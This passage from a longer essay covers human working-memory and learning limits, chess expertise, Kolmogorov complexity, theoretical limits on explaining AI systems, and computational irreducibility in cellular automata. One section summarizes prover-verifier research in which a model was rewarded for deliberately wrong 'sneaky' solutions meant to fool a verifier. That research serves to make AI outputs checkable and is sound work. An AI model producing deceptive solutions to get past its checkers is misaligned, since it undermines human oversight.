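A typical English-speaking adult knows about 40,000 words and idioms, so a thousand types of chick may not be too many to learn. But the amount of material is only one obstacle. Someone who has learned a complete guide must still hold enough of it in mind at once to make a decision, and will probably forget the rarer parts unless they keep coming up.

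### From seven items to four

In the 1950s the American psychologist George Miller compared how many items of different kinds people can repeat after hearing them once. They managed about nine binary digits (each 0 or 1), seven decimal digits, or five short words drawn at random from a set of 1,000. These lists contain very different amounts of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a binary digit carries 1 bit, a decimal digit about 3.3 bits and each of the words about 10. The nine binary digits therefore contain 9 bits and the five words about 50.

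If working memory held a fixed number of bits, people who can repeat seven decimal digits, or 23 bits, could repeat only two or three words. They can repeat more, and Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, which are familiar patterns that memory treats as single items, almost regardless of how much information each chunk contains.

Miller's figure of seven was too high. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan called seven a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argued from a wide range of experiments that the real limit is three to five chunks. His later article *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the same range for young adults. It separates this limit from the ability to repeat a list, which varies with the task. People can repeat a phone number by grouping the digits or saying them over silently, but following an explanation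 also requires thinking about the items, so the smaller number is the better guide to how much a learner can take in.

### How many variables people can reason about together

Suppose a rook sacrifice works better when the opponent's king is exposed. The effect of one variable then depends on another, which statisticians call a two-way interaction. If an exposed king matters more while the queens are still on the board, the interaction is three-way. If that difference also depends on whether pawns block the centre, it is four-way. Four yes-or-no variables can combine in 16 ways, and five in 32. A player who ignores one of them may mistake a bad sacrifice for a good one, or the reverse.

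In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the Australian psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues reported asking people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. According to a summary of the study quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), the participants were academics who often interpreted this type of data.

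The participants had graphs to look at, so forgetting the data was probably not the problem. Halford had said in a University of Queensland news release (1998) that overloaded people typically have all the knowledge they need but cannot integrate it all in a single decision. In another University of Queensland release (2005), he warned that they may simplify the task and make the wrong choice. Something similar may explain why the rule for three-move wins made people worse at the Island Game.

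Halford's team chose problems that people could not easily split into smaller ones, but many decisions involve dozens of factors that hardly interact. For example, a doctor who adds up points for ten risk factors has to remember only the running total. So a long list of relevant factors doesn't show that a decision is too complex for a person. The complexity depends on how many of the factors change one another's effects.

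### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many possible moves as weaker players did, but better ones. He also showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and weaker players did much worse.

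William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner in *Perception in Chess* (1973). After one look at positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the other two, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore remembered more of a real position because he recognised groups of pieces in it, not because he had an unusually good memory in general.

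To find out which pieces formed a chunk, Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. They assumed that the pieces a player placed after one glance belonged to one chunk. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between those pieces, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk. If a master has room for about five chunks and remembers 20 pieces, each chunk must hold about four.

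Their master remembered fewer pieces than de Groot's, perhaps because some of the positions came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. He complained that some looked "unreasonable". With a new set of positions from master games, his score rose from 62% to 81%. He recognised four of these nine positions but remembered them hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so he was not simply recalling games he knew.

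Later research changed parts of this account. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed other experiments and found that strong players generally keep a small advantage even on random boards. This fits the theory fairly well, because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them. In other experiments, masters usually recalled no more than three chunks, but one chunk could contain as many as 15 pieces. According to a newer theory, masters also know templates, large patterns with some details left open.

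The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. A computer simulation of chess memory supports this figure, though critics think it is too high. Players remember mirrored positions less well, which suggests that each chunk is a particular pattern on particular squares. If so, the 50,000 may include the same idea many times, and a pupil who grasped the idea might need fewer chunks.

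### What it costs to build a chunk

Reaching a high level at chess takes about 10,000 hours of practice, by one common estimate. Someone who learns 50,000 patterns in that time learns five an hour. This rate is very rough, since both figures are uncertain and players learn other things as well. At the same rate, a chick sexer would need about 200 hours to learn a thousand types.

Professional chick sexers took years to reach their best. They had to train their hands, but the rarity of some types probably held them back more than the limits of their memory did. A chess program can train on far more positions than anyone could see in a lifetime, so its network may respond to patterns that a human player would meet once a decade. A teacher could collect examples of such a pattern and teach it in an afternoon, but the pupil would rarely get to use it and might forget it before the first chance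 came.

Learners also can't make chunks as large as they like. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised translating strings of binary digits into shorter codes. He could repeat 12 octal digits (0 to 7). Each can stand for three binary digits, and with that code he could repeat 36 binary digits. Coding the binary digits in groups of four or five should have let him repeat 48 or 60, but he reached only about 40 with either. Other people, who had learned such codes for just a few minutes, improved less than expected from their memory for the coded digits. They seemed to lose part of the next group while they were still translating the last one.

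A coach who finds a complicated pattern in a program's play can't make it easy for pupils just by naming it. Pupils have to practise until they can recall the pattern immediately from its name. Until then, each use of the name takes up some of the working memory they need for thinking.

### The human window

Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* uses the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook to illustrate Michie's balance between memory and calculation.

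In 1977, a year before Browne's games, two strong players repeatedly failed to win this ending against Ken Thompson's database in Toronto. One of them was Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess. Chase and Simon thank Berliner for serving as a subject, so he was presumably the master they tested. He could remember 16 pieces after a five-second look, so he must have been able to hold this ending's four pieces in mind. He lacked patterns that would tell him what to do against a perfect defence, which no human opponent had ever given him.

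The two players wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Michie pointed out that neither Thompson nor the program could tell them, because the database contained only positions and moves, and nothing like "drive the enemy king to the edge". He put its size at about 4 million entries, roughly twice ChessBase's count, perhaps because his figure covered both sides' moves.

Anyone could use a printed copy of the database by looking up the position and playing the move listed. At 400 entries to a page, it would fill 10,000 pages. But memorising it at five entries an hour would take 800,000 hours, or 400 years of full-time work.

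The opposite approach is to learn only the rules of chess and calculate everything else. This takes almost no memory, and every step makes sense. But if each side had just ten moves to choose from, looking three moves ahead for both sides would mean examining a million sequences. A player who checked one per second would need more than 11 days.

Other methods fall between these extremes and use some memory and some calculation. A player could sort positions into types and learn a good move for each, or divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and calculate only as far as the next goal. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of methods that people can both understand and carry out. A method can fall outside this window even if every part is simple. Van Emden and Vellino note that a player could in principle divide the ending into a great many small stages, each easy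 to understand, but there would be too many to use.

Michie did not assume that every task has such a window. Whether one exists must also depend on the standard of performance required. A player who has to win within fifty moves can use a crude method that wastes some of them, whereas perfect play might need thousands of exceptions. Browne's win in the rematch suggests that a human window exists for winning within fifty moves, but not that one exists for perfect play.

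### What forty years of study could add up to

Working memory limits how much people can consider at once. To estimate how much they can store over years, the psychologist Thomas Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Minutes or days later, the participants took tests, such as multiple-choice questions, that could detect even vague memories. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for guessing. He then divided the amount the participants remembered by the time they had spent on the material. The rate was close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to a little over a billion bits, which would easily fit on a memory stick.

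A more generous limit comes from how fast people can take in information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts this at about 10 bits a second for a wide range of activities. A fast typist copies ten letters a second, which is about 10 bits, because each letter of English carries about 1 bit when readers can usually guess what comes next. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. A person who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would collect about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes.

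The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he accepted it for conscious tasks. Landauer did not measure bodily skills such as cycling either. Both estimates are therefore more useful for judging whether someone could learn a theory than whether they could learn a craft.

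Someone who studies for 2,000 hours a year over a forty-year career has 80,000 hours.

| What the learner does | Assumed rate | Total after 80,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reads text | 250 words a minute | 1.2 billion words |
| Remembers information | 2 bits a second (Landauer) | About 580 million bits |
| Learns patterns | 5 an hour (chess masters) | 400,000 patterns |

At 1 bit a letter and five letters a word, 580 million bits is the information in about 115 million words, or about 1,150 books of 100,000 words each. The learner would have read 12,000 such books and kept about a tenth of their contents. Merkle thinks Landauer's estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the true figure could be a hundred books or several thousand.

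The lower end seems more likely for knowledge that people can use. Few people can study with full concentration for eight hours a day, and recognising the right answer a few days later is easier than solving a new problem years later. Language is a useful comparison because people use what they learn of it. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an English speaker has learned roughly 12.5 million bits about the language by age 18, nearly all of it word meanings. Their estimates range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

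The central figure comes to nearly 2,000 bits a day, which a person would take in within 17 minutes at Landauer's rate. Children spend far longer than that hearing and using language. A person learning at the children's rate for forty years would take in less than 30 million bits, about a twentieth of the total in the table. This estimate may be too low, because children learn much else at the same time.

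A neural network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits. That is 28 times what the learner in the table could remember, so nobody could memorize such a network. But its file size is only an upper limit on what there is to learn. Its description length, the length of the shortest text that would state the same knowledge, may be far smaller.

### What paper, colleagues and software can add

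Most people can hold only a few digits in mind, but they can multiply two twenty-digit numbers on paper because each step involves only two or three digits and the rest are written down. Paper would have helped Halford's participants much less, because their problems did not split into such small steps and they already had graphs in front of them.

They could perhaps have split a five-way interaction into two four-way ones, one for each value of the fifth variable. But to compare the two, they would have had to remember each as a single item, which would be possible only if the pattern was already familiar. People can also keep fewer items in mind by merging variables. A doctor who calculates body mass index replaces height and weight with one number. This works well unless height has some effect of its own, which the doctor can't see from the index.

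A hundred specialists who have each studied for forty years have 8 million hours of study between them, and a team like the one that discovered the Higgs boson can know far more than any member. But the specialists can't tell one another everything they know. Someone speaking at a pace comfortable for listeners conveys about 13 bits a second, according to Zheng and Meister. A specialist who had remembered 580 million bits would need about 12,000 hours to recite them, or six years of full-time talking, and the listeners would forget most of what they heard.

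Specialists therefore tell one another mainly their conclusions. An engine maker can give an aircraft designer the engine's weight, size and thrust and leave out how it works. Sharing only conclusions is harder when the best choice for each part depends on details of all the others, because the specialists don't know which details their colleagues need. They can pass drafts back and forth until the design stops improving, but they may end up with a design that no single change would improve and miss a better one that requires five changes at once.

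A computer can search for such combinations, and people can use the answer without understanding it, but supervising the computer is difficult without that understanding. Van Emden and Vellino describe a Dutch steel mill of the 1970s in which slabs of hot steel ran through a series of rollers, each turning faster than the one before. The company gave a computer control of the speeds and kept the operators on to step in if it went wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was working better than they could. They learned to stand back, and then failed to act when they needed to.

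## Estimating how short an explanation can be

If someone who studies for forty years retains about half a billion bits, whether they could learn a body of knowledge depends on how short an explanation of it can be. The size of the file that holds the knowledge may be a poor guide to that length. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of a text that repeats "01" a million times. It is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it.

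The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the text and then stops. It is the text's description length when the description is written in a programming language. The idea also applies to skills. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of a chess program is the length of the shortest program that would choose the same move in every position.

A program may be shorter in one programming language than in another, but the difference can never exceed the length of a translator between the two languages. The same translator works for every program, and it adds little to the length of a billion-bit program. With people, teaching the terms used in an explanation can take longer than giving the explanation. "Start a minority attack" is a complete instruction to a strong chess player, but a beginner would need several lessons to understand it.

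### Most texts have no shorter description

Three binary digits can form eight texts, from 000 to 111. Only seven programs are shorter than three digits: four have two digits, two have one, and one is empty. Each program prints at most one text, so at least one of the eight texts has no program shorter than itself.

The shortage of short programs gets worse as texts get longer. There are 1,048,576 texts of 20 binary digits but only 2,047 programs of ten digits or fewer, so fewer than one text in 500 can shrink to half its length. For texts of 100 digits, the proportion is less than one in 500 trillion. Yampolskiy used a theorem of this kind to argue that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible.

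But these figures are for texts chosen at random, and nobody acquires knowledge that way. A network that plays well in positions it was not trained on must have learned regularities that hold across many positions. If good moves had no pattern, training on some positions would not have helped with others. Its success on new positions is therefore evidence that its knowledge can be described much more briefly than by listing all the answers, though the description may still be too long for a person to learn.

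### Why a failed search proves little

Running every program, shortest first, until one prints a given text is not a reliable way to find the text's Kolmogorov complexity, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell which ones. Someone who has waited a year for a short program to finish can't tell whether it will run forever or is about to print the text.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. Suppose that a program called Measure, a million bits long, could. A second program could then go through all texts in order, run Measure on each, and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. Such a text must exist, because there are more texts than programs of a billion bits or fewer. The second program needs only a few lines besides Measure, so it is little more than a million bits long. Yet it prints a text that should need a program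 of more than a billion bits. This is a contradiction, so Measure cannot exist.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that proofs don't solve the problem. For any consistent set of axioms, there is some length beyond which nobody can use them to prove that a particular text needs a program that long. Otherwise a short program could search through all the proofs until it found one showing that some text needs a much longer program, and then print that text, contradicting the proof.

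These results mean that failing to find a short explanation of a body of knowledge, even for years, does not prove that none exists, although finding one that works would prove that one does. For example, in 2015 Rajveer Meena set a world record by reciting 70,000 decimals of pi from memory. Suzuki and Wang calculate that 70,000 arbitrary digits would contain about 233,000 bits. Someone who did not recognise pi would probably find no pattern in its digits, but a program of a few lines can print all 70,000.

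The same thing happens with human skills. If Biederman had given up on the pictures of chicks after fifteen years, he might reasonably have concluded that the skill could not be put into words.

Failure to find a shorter explanation is stronger evidence that none exists when the same methods have already shortened explanations of similar knowledge, because success was then reasonable to expect. Even so, it shows only that certain people using certain methods did not find one, so the claim that none exists needs further argument.

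### Why a network's parameter count is only an upper bound

People often judge how much a network knows by its number of parameters. Suzuki and Wang point out that the parameters, together with the code that runs them, are a complete explanation of what the network does.

A network's parameters are only one description of its behaviour, and there may be much shorter ones. Engineers can often round the parameters from 16 bits to 4 with little effect on the answers, which suggests that most of the digits carried no useful knowledge. Training also starts from random numbers, and traces of them may remain in the finished network without affecting what it does. Even the order of the parameters can vary, because swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

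A large neural network need not contain a large amount of irreducible detail. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In principle, rerunning its training program with the same random numbers and the same order of calculations would produce the same network. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore no greater than the combined length of the training program, the rules and whatever it takes to specify the random numbers, which can be far shorter than a list of millions of parameters. A pupil couldn't use that description, because rerunning the training would take far more calculation than a person could do.

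The parameter count sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest program, but a useful lesson may be longer because a teacher has to supply background, examples and repetition that a computer doesn't need. A network of a million bits could need an explanation several times as long, though people could probably leave out much of what the network contains.

### Trading accuracy for length

Kolmogorov complexity measures the shortest description that reproduces something exactly, but pupils rarely need an exact copy. Suppose a coach compares a chess program's decisions about rook sacrifices with the rule "sacrifice when the enemy king is exposed". The rule matches the program's decision in 80% of the positions where the question comes up. The other 20% fall into 200 types of exception, each of which takes one sentence to describe. Ten common types account for 10% of all the positions, 40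 less common types for another 6%, and 150 rare types for the last 4%.

| What the pupil learns | Length in sentences | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 1 | 80% |
| The rule and the 10 common exceptions | 11 | 90% |
| The rule and 50 exceptions | 51 | 96% |
| The rule and all 200 exceptions | 201 | 100% |

Each of the first ten exceptions adds one percentage point on average, whereas each of the last 150 adds less than 0.03. Explaining the program's judgement fully takes 201 sentences, but 11 sentences explain most of it. A claim about how long an explanation has to be therefore needs to specify how accurate the explanation should be.

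Percentages can mislead if some mistakes are worse than others. Missing a rare exception may lose the game, in which case the coach should teach that exception early. The hatchery that charged chick sexers for their mistakes needed them to be right more than 90% of the time.

The example also assumes that one rule covers most cases. At the other extreme, there might be 1,000 equally common types of position, with the right decision for each set by a coin toss. A pupil who memorised 600 of them and guessed the other 400 would be right about 80% of the time, the same accuracy that the pupil in the first example reached with one sentence. Researchers can find out which situation applies by comparing explanations of different lengths, as they could with the loan network.

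### What Rao's limits on explanation rule out

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) studies this trade-off mathematically. It defines the explanation error, for any AI system and any length limit, as the smallest error that any program within the limit can achieve. The central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation gave the same output as the system for every input, it would itself be a complete description of the system, so the system would be no more complex than the explanation.

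The theorem is correct, but a single mistake in a trillion cases could satisfy it. Rao uses it to argue that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, which Rao thinks may conflict with the demand for accuracy. Rao's conclusion follows if "negligible" means that the explanation never differs from the system. If regulators would accept an explanation that is wrong in 1% of cases, the theorem does not rule out the combination.

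Rao also makes a much stronger claim, that for almost all yes-or-no tables filled in at random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the entries. This can't be right, because memorising 60% of such a table and guessing the rest gives the wrong answer only about 20% of the time. The proof works only for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table.

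The paper also considers systems whose output changes gradually as the inputs change. One can always describe such a system approximately by dividing the range of each input into steps and listing the output for every combination. With ten steps per input, two inputs have 100 combinations and ten have 10 billion. Rao concludes that systems with many inputs are particularly difficult to explain, but this method gives only an upper limit on the length of an explanation. A system that adds up its ten inputs also changes gradually, and a short sentence describes it completely.

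The paper also contains some encouraging results. In practice, measurements often vary together, so data with 1,000 measurements may vary in only about ten independent ways. An explanation that covers just those variations can be far shorter. It can be shorter still if it only has to cover cases close to a particular one, as when a bank tells an applicant how much more income would have changed its decision.

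### The conflict between performance, brevity and completeness

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit that also accounts for how well the AI performs. They show that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the AI does it well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour. Their proof assumes only that people can't understand an explanation that is too long, so they don't try to define understanding.

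They measure performance by how much the right answer would surprise the model. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits, because three binary digits are enough to pick out one possibility in eight. Apart from some small corrections, the theorem says that

length of the explanation + surprise of the right answer ≥ Kolmogorov complexity of the right answer, given the question.

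Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can work out what probability the model gives to each possible answer. They then need only a short code to pick out the right one, provided that the model gave it a high probability. The explanation and the code together describe the right answer, so their combined length can't be less than the length of its shortest description.

A model might know the birth dates of a million people born in the same century. Each date is one of about 36,500 days, so specifying it takes roughly 15 bits. If nothing about the names or the other dates reveals it, the million dates have a complexity of about 15 million bits. The theorem applies if we treat the million questions as one long question. If the model is nearly certain of every date, a complete explanation of the model must contain at least about 15 million bits, or as much text as three or four books.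 Each date is easy to learn, and the explanation is long only because there are so many dates.

In chess, by contrast, the theorem sets almost no minimum length for an explanation. The rules fit on a few pages, and a short program could find the best move in any position by examining every possible continuation, given enough time. The right moves therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, however hard they are to find. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they did not consider running time and suggest it for later work.

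They also acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of the tasks that large models perform. They think the complexity is high because programs couldn't write good text until models became very large. That is reasonable evidence, but there may be a much smaller program that nobody has thought of.

The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang don't yet address how much an explanation could achieve if it were right 95% of the time. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should expect every explanation to be incomplete. A coach who teaches 11 sentences out of 201 is already explaining selectively in this way.

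### Li's "factorization gap"

People might be able to follow a long explanation if it consisted of many small steps, but Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, proposes that some strategies can't be explained this way. In Li's view, people understand a move when they can factor it into a chain of steps or "proverbs", each simple enough to take in at once. If a strategy has no such chain, there is a "factorization gap" between what the machine does and what people can follow. People can then check that the strategy succeeds and memorise its moves, but can't learn why it works.

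Li derives the limit on a single step from the physics of heat. According to the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle (not to be confused with the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated human memory), erasing a bit of information must release at least a certain tiny amount of heat. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase only a limited number of bits a second. Li postulates that this limits how complex a change a mind can process as a single meaning, and that a machine with more power can process changes that no human could.

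But the limit is far too high to explain what people find hard. At body temperature, 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. At that rate, all 16 billion bits of a network with a billion parameters would need a few trillionths of a second, whereas people take in about 10 bits a second. In Halford's experiments, people were already guessing when five variables interacted, which suggests a more relevant limit.

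Li's main evidence is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later saw it as decisive. This shows only that they misjudged it at the time. To show that the move has no explanation they could follow, someone would have to rule out every possible chain of steps, not just fail to find one that works.

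Li also concludes that a system must become less interpretable to a given observer as its predictions approach the best possible accuracy. Kepler's ellipses are a counterexample, because they were simpler than the older systems of circles upon circles and predicted the positions of the planets better. The factorization gap Li proposes may still exist for some strategies, but Li hasn't proved it.

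### When a simple model does just as well

A person who wants good decisions may not need an explanation of the opaque system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make important decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use ones that are simple from the start. Contrary to common belief, she thought, simpler models are often just as accurate, especially for data in tables where each column means something, such as age or income.

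One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 factors, and its makers keep the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues used a computer to search for a short list of rules that would do the same job. Their list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

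The list does not explain COMPAS, and their predictions may differ for many individuals even though they are equally accurate. Someone who learned the rules could predict arrests as well as COMPAS does but might not be able to predict COMPAS's output. For most purposes, predicting arrests is what matters. A complicated model's size is also poor evidence of how much there is to learn, because another model may perform as well with far less detail.

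Rudin explains why this happens using Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the best model of some type is right 68% of the time, its Rashomon set might include every model of that type that is right at least 67% of the time. Rudin and her colleagues Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr argued that a large set is likely to contain a simple model. A large set is spread over more of the possible models, so it has more chances to include one that people can read.

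Chance makes these sets larger. Suppose one model identifies the more likely outcome in 95% of cases and a simpler one in 85%. If the less likely outcome occurs 30% of the time, the first model will be right 68% of the time and the second 64%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four, which a test with few cases might miss. Whether someone will be arrested depends heavily on luck, so a crude rule can come close to the best possible prediction.

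Chess is different because luck plays no part in whether a move is good, and a single bad move can lose a game. So the set of models that play nearly as well as Stockfish may be much smaller, and there is less reason to expect it to include a simple one. In the experiment by Spangher and colleagues, written criteria for judging short stories also performed much worse than a trained network. Rudin's results are a good reason to look for a simple model before accepting an opaque one, but they don't show that a simple model exists in the domains where machines most clearly outperform people.

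A simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. The number of possible rule lists grows rapidly with the number of factors, and a method that adds one rule at a time may miss the best combination. So if a standard method gives a poor result, the data may still have a simple pattern.

### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Developers can also train a model to explain itself more clearly, but doing so may make it less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school maths problems. They called a solution legible if people could follow it well enough to spot any mistakes.

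A model was first rewarded only for getting the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

The researchers then tried a game between two models. A prover wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier judged whether they were correct. Sometimes the researchers told the prover to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. At other times they told it to be sneaky and rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, they trained a new verifier for the next round on solutions from the earlier ones, including the deceptive solutions. Over time, the mistakes in the sneaky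 solutions became subtler, and the verifiers became harder to fool.

By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as those of the original model, even though the prover now solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

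This tax is weak evidence about the limits of human understanding, because almost any adult can follow a good solution to a primary-school maths problem. The prover had to find the answer and present it clearly in the same text, which may have lowered its accuracy. The contractors only checked solutions, and nobody tested whether they could solve similar problems afterwards. The researchers also point out that a solution can be easy to check without showing how the model reached it.

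*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the tax by using two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The researchers leave the solver unchanged and train the translator. In their experiments, the solutions became more legible without any loss of accuracy. They have not yet measured how much easier people find the rewritten solutions. A translator can help only if the solution has a version short enough for people to read.

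## Recognising problems that have no shortcut

A short explanation can still be of little use. The rules of chess are short, for example, but working out the best move from them takes too long. The same problem arises in systems so simple that a person can check every step.

### Running Rule 30 by hand

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is either 0 (white) or 1 (black), and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

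Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.

Suppose the first row has a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. The 1 takes the opposite of the 0 on its left, so it stays 1. The cell to its left has a 1 on its right, so it also takes the opposite of the 0 on its left and becomes 1. The cell to the right of the 1 is 0 and has a 0 on its right, so it copies the 1 on its left. All other cells stay 0, and the new row is 111 with 0s on both sides.

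| Step | Row | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

Wolfram has studied the middle column of Rule 30 for decades. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he reports that it doesn't settle into a repeating pattern in the first billion steps. Of those billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, almost exactly half. He tried many statistical tests and a neural network on the column and found nothing that helps predict it.

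Finding the middle cell at step *n* by running the rule takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> updates. A person who made one update a second would need nearly three hours to reach step 100 and more than eleven days to reach step 1,000.

### A similar rule that has a shortcut

Rule 30 can also be written as arithmetic. The new cell is 0 if the sum of the three cells plus the product of the middle and right ones is even, and 1 if it is odd. Leaving out the product gives Rule 150, which is much easier to predict.

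When the cellular automaton Rule 150 starts from a single 1, any cell in the column next to the middle one can be found from its row number alone. If the starting row is numbered 1, the cell is 1 when its row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and 0 otherwise. The number 1,000,000 ends in six zeros in binary, so the cell in that row is 0. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates.

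Wolfram has suspected since the early 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that they have no such shortcut. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is one of them, but nobody has proved it. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column. Does it ever start to repeat? Do the two colours occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the *n*th cell always take work at least proportional to *n*?

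The first question was still open in September 2026. That month, Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the column can't settle permanently on one colour, though it might still settle into a longer repeating pattern. On the third question, *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any method needing fewer than *n*<sup>2</sup> updates would already be of interest.

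Researchers have at least ruled out a shortcut for Rule 30 as simple as the one for Rule 150. A machine with only four internal states could use the Rule 150 shortcut by reading the row number's binary digits from right to left and keeping track of the zeros. According to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), a machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states to produce Rule 30's middle column. A different type of shortcut may still exist.

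Parts of Rule 30's pattern are easy to predict. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (Rowland, 2006) used regularities near the right-hand edge to compute 121 diagonals as far as row 2<sup>40</sup>, more than a trillion rows down. So a system can have a shortcut for some questions and apparently none for others.

### What is known about Rule 110

The evidence is stronger for Rule 110. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes the rule in a sentence: a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

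No method can find the result of a trillion steps of Rule 110 in a few dozen operations for every starting row, and shorten longer runs just as dramatically. Programmers can translate any slow program into a starting row, so such a method would give them the program's result almost at once. Theorists have proved that some problems can't be solved that quickly.

This argument works only if the translation is efficient. In Cook's original proof, the number of Rule 110 steps grew exponentially with the length of the program's run, so a shortcut through those steps might have saved nothing overall. Neary and Woods found a much faster translation, which they describe in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011). Their translation also implies that even a very large number of parallel processors couldn't predict Rule 110 quickly, unless they could quickly solve every problem that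 an ordinary computer solves in a reasonable time, which most theorists doubt.

Neither result rules out a method that halves the work, or one that works only for certain starting rows, such as a row of 0s, which never changes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding from Rule 110's universality that there are no shortcuts at all. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal.

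### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

"No shortcut" is hard to define exactly. Requiring every method of finding the *n*th row of Rule 30 to produce all the earlier rows first is too strict, because a program could run the rule with the colours swapped and swap them back at the end. It would skip all of Rule 30's earlier rows without saving any work.

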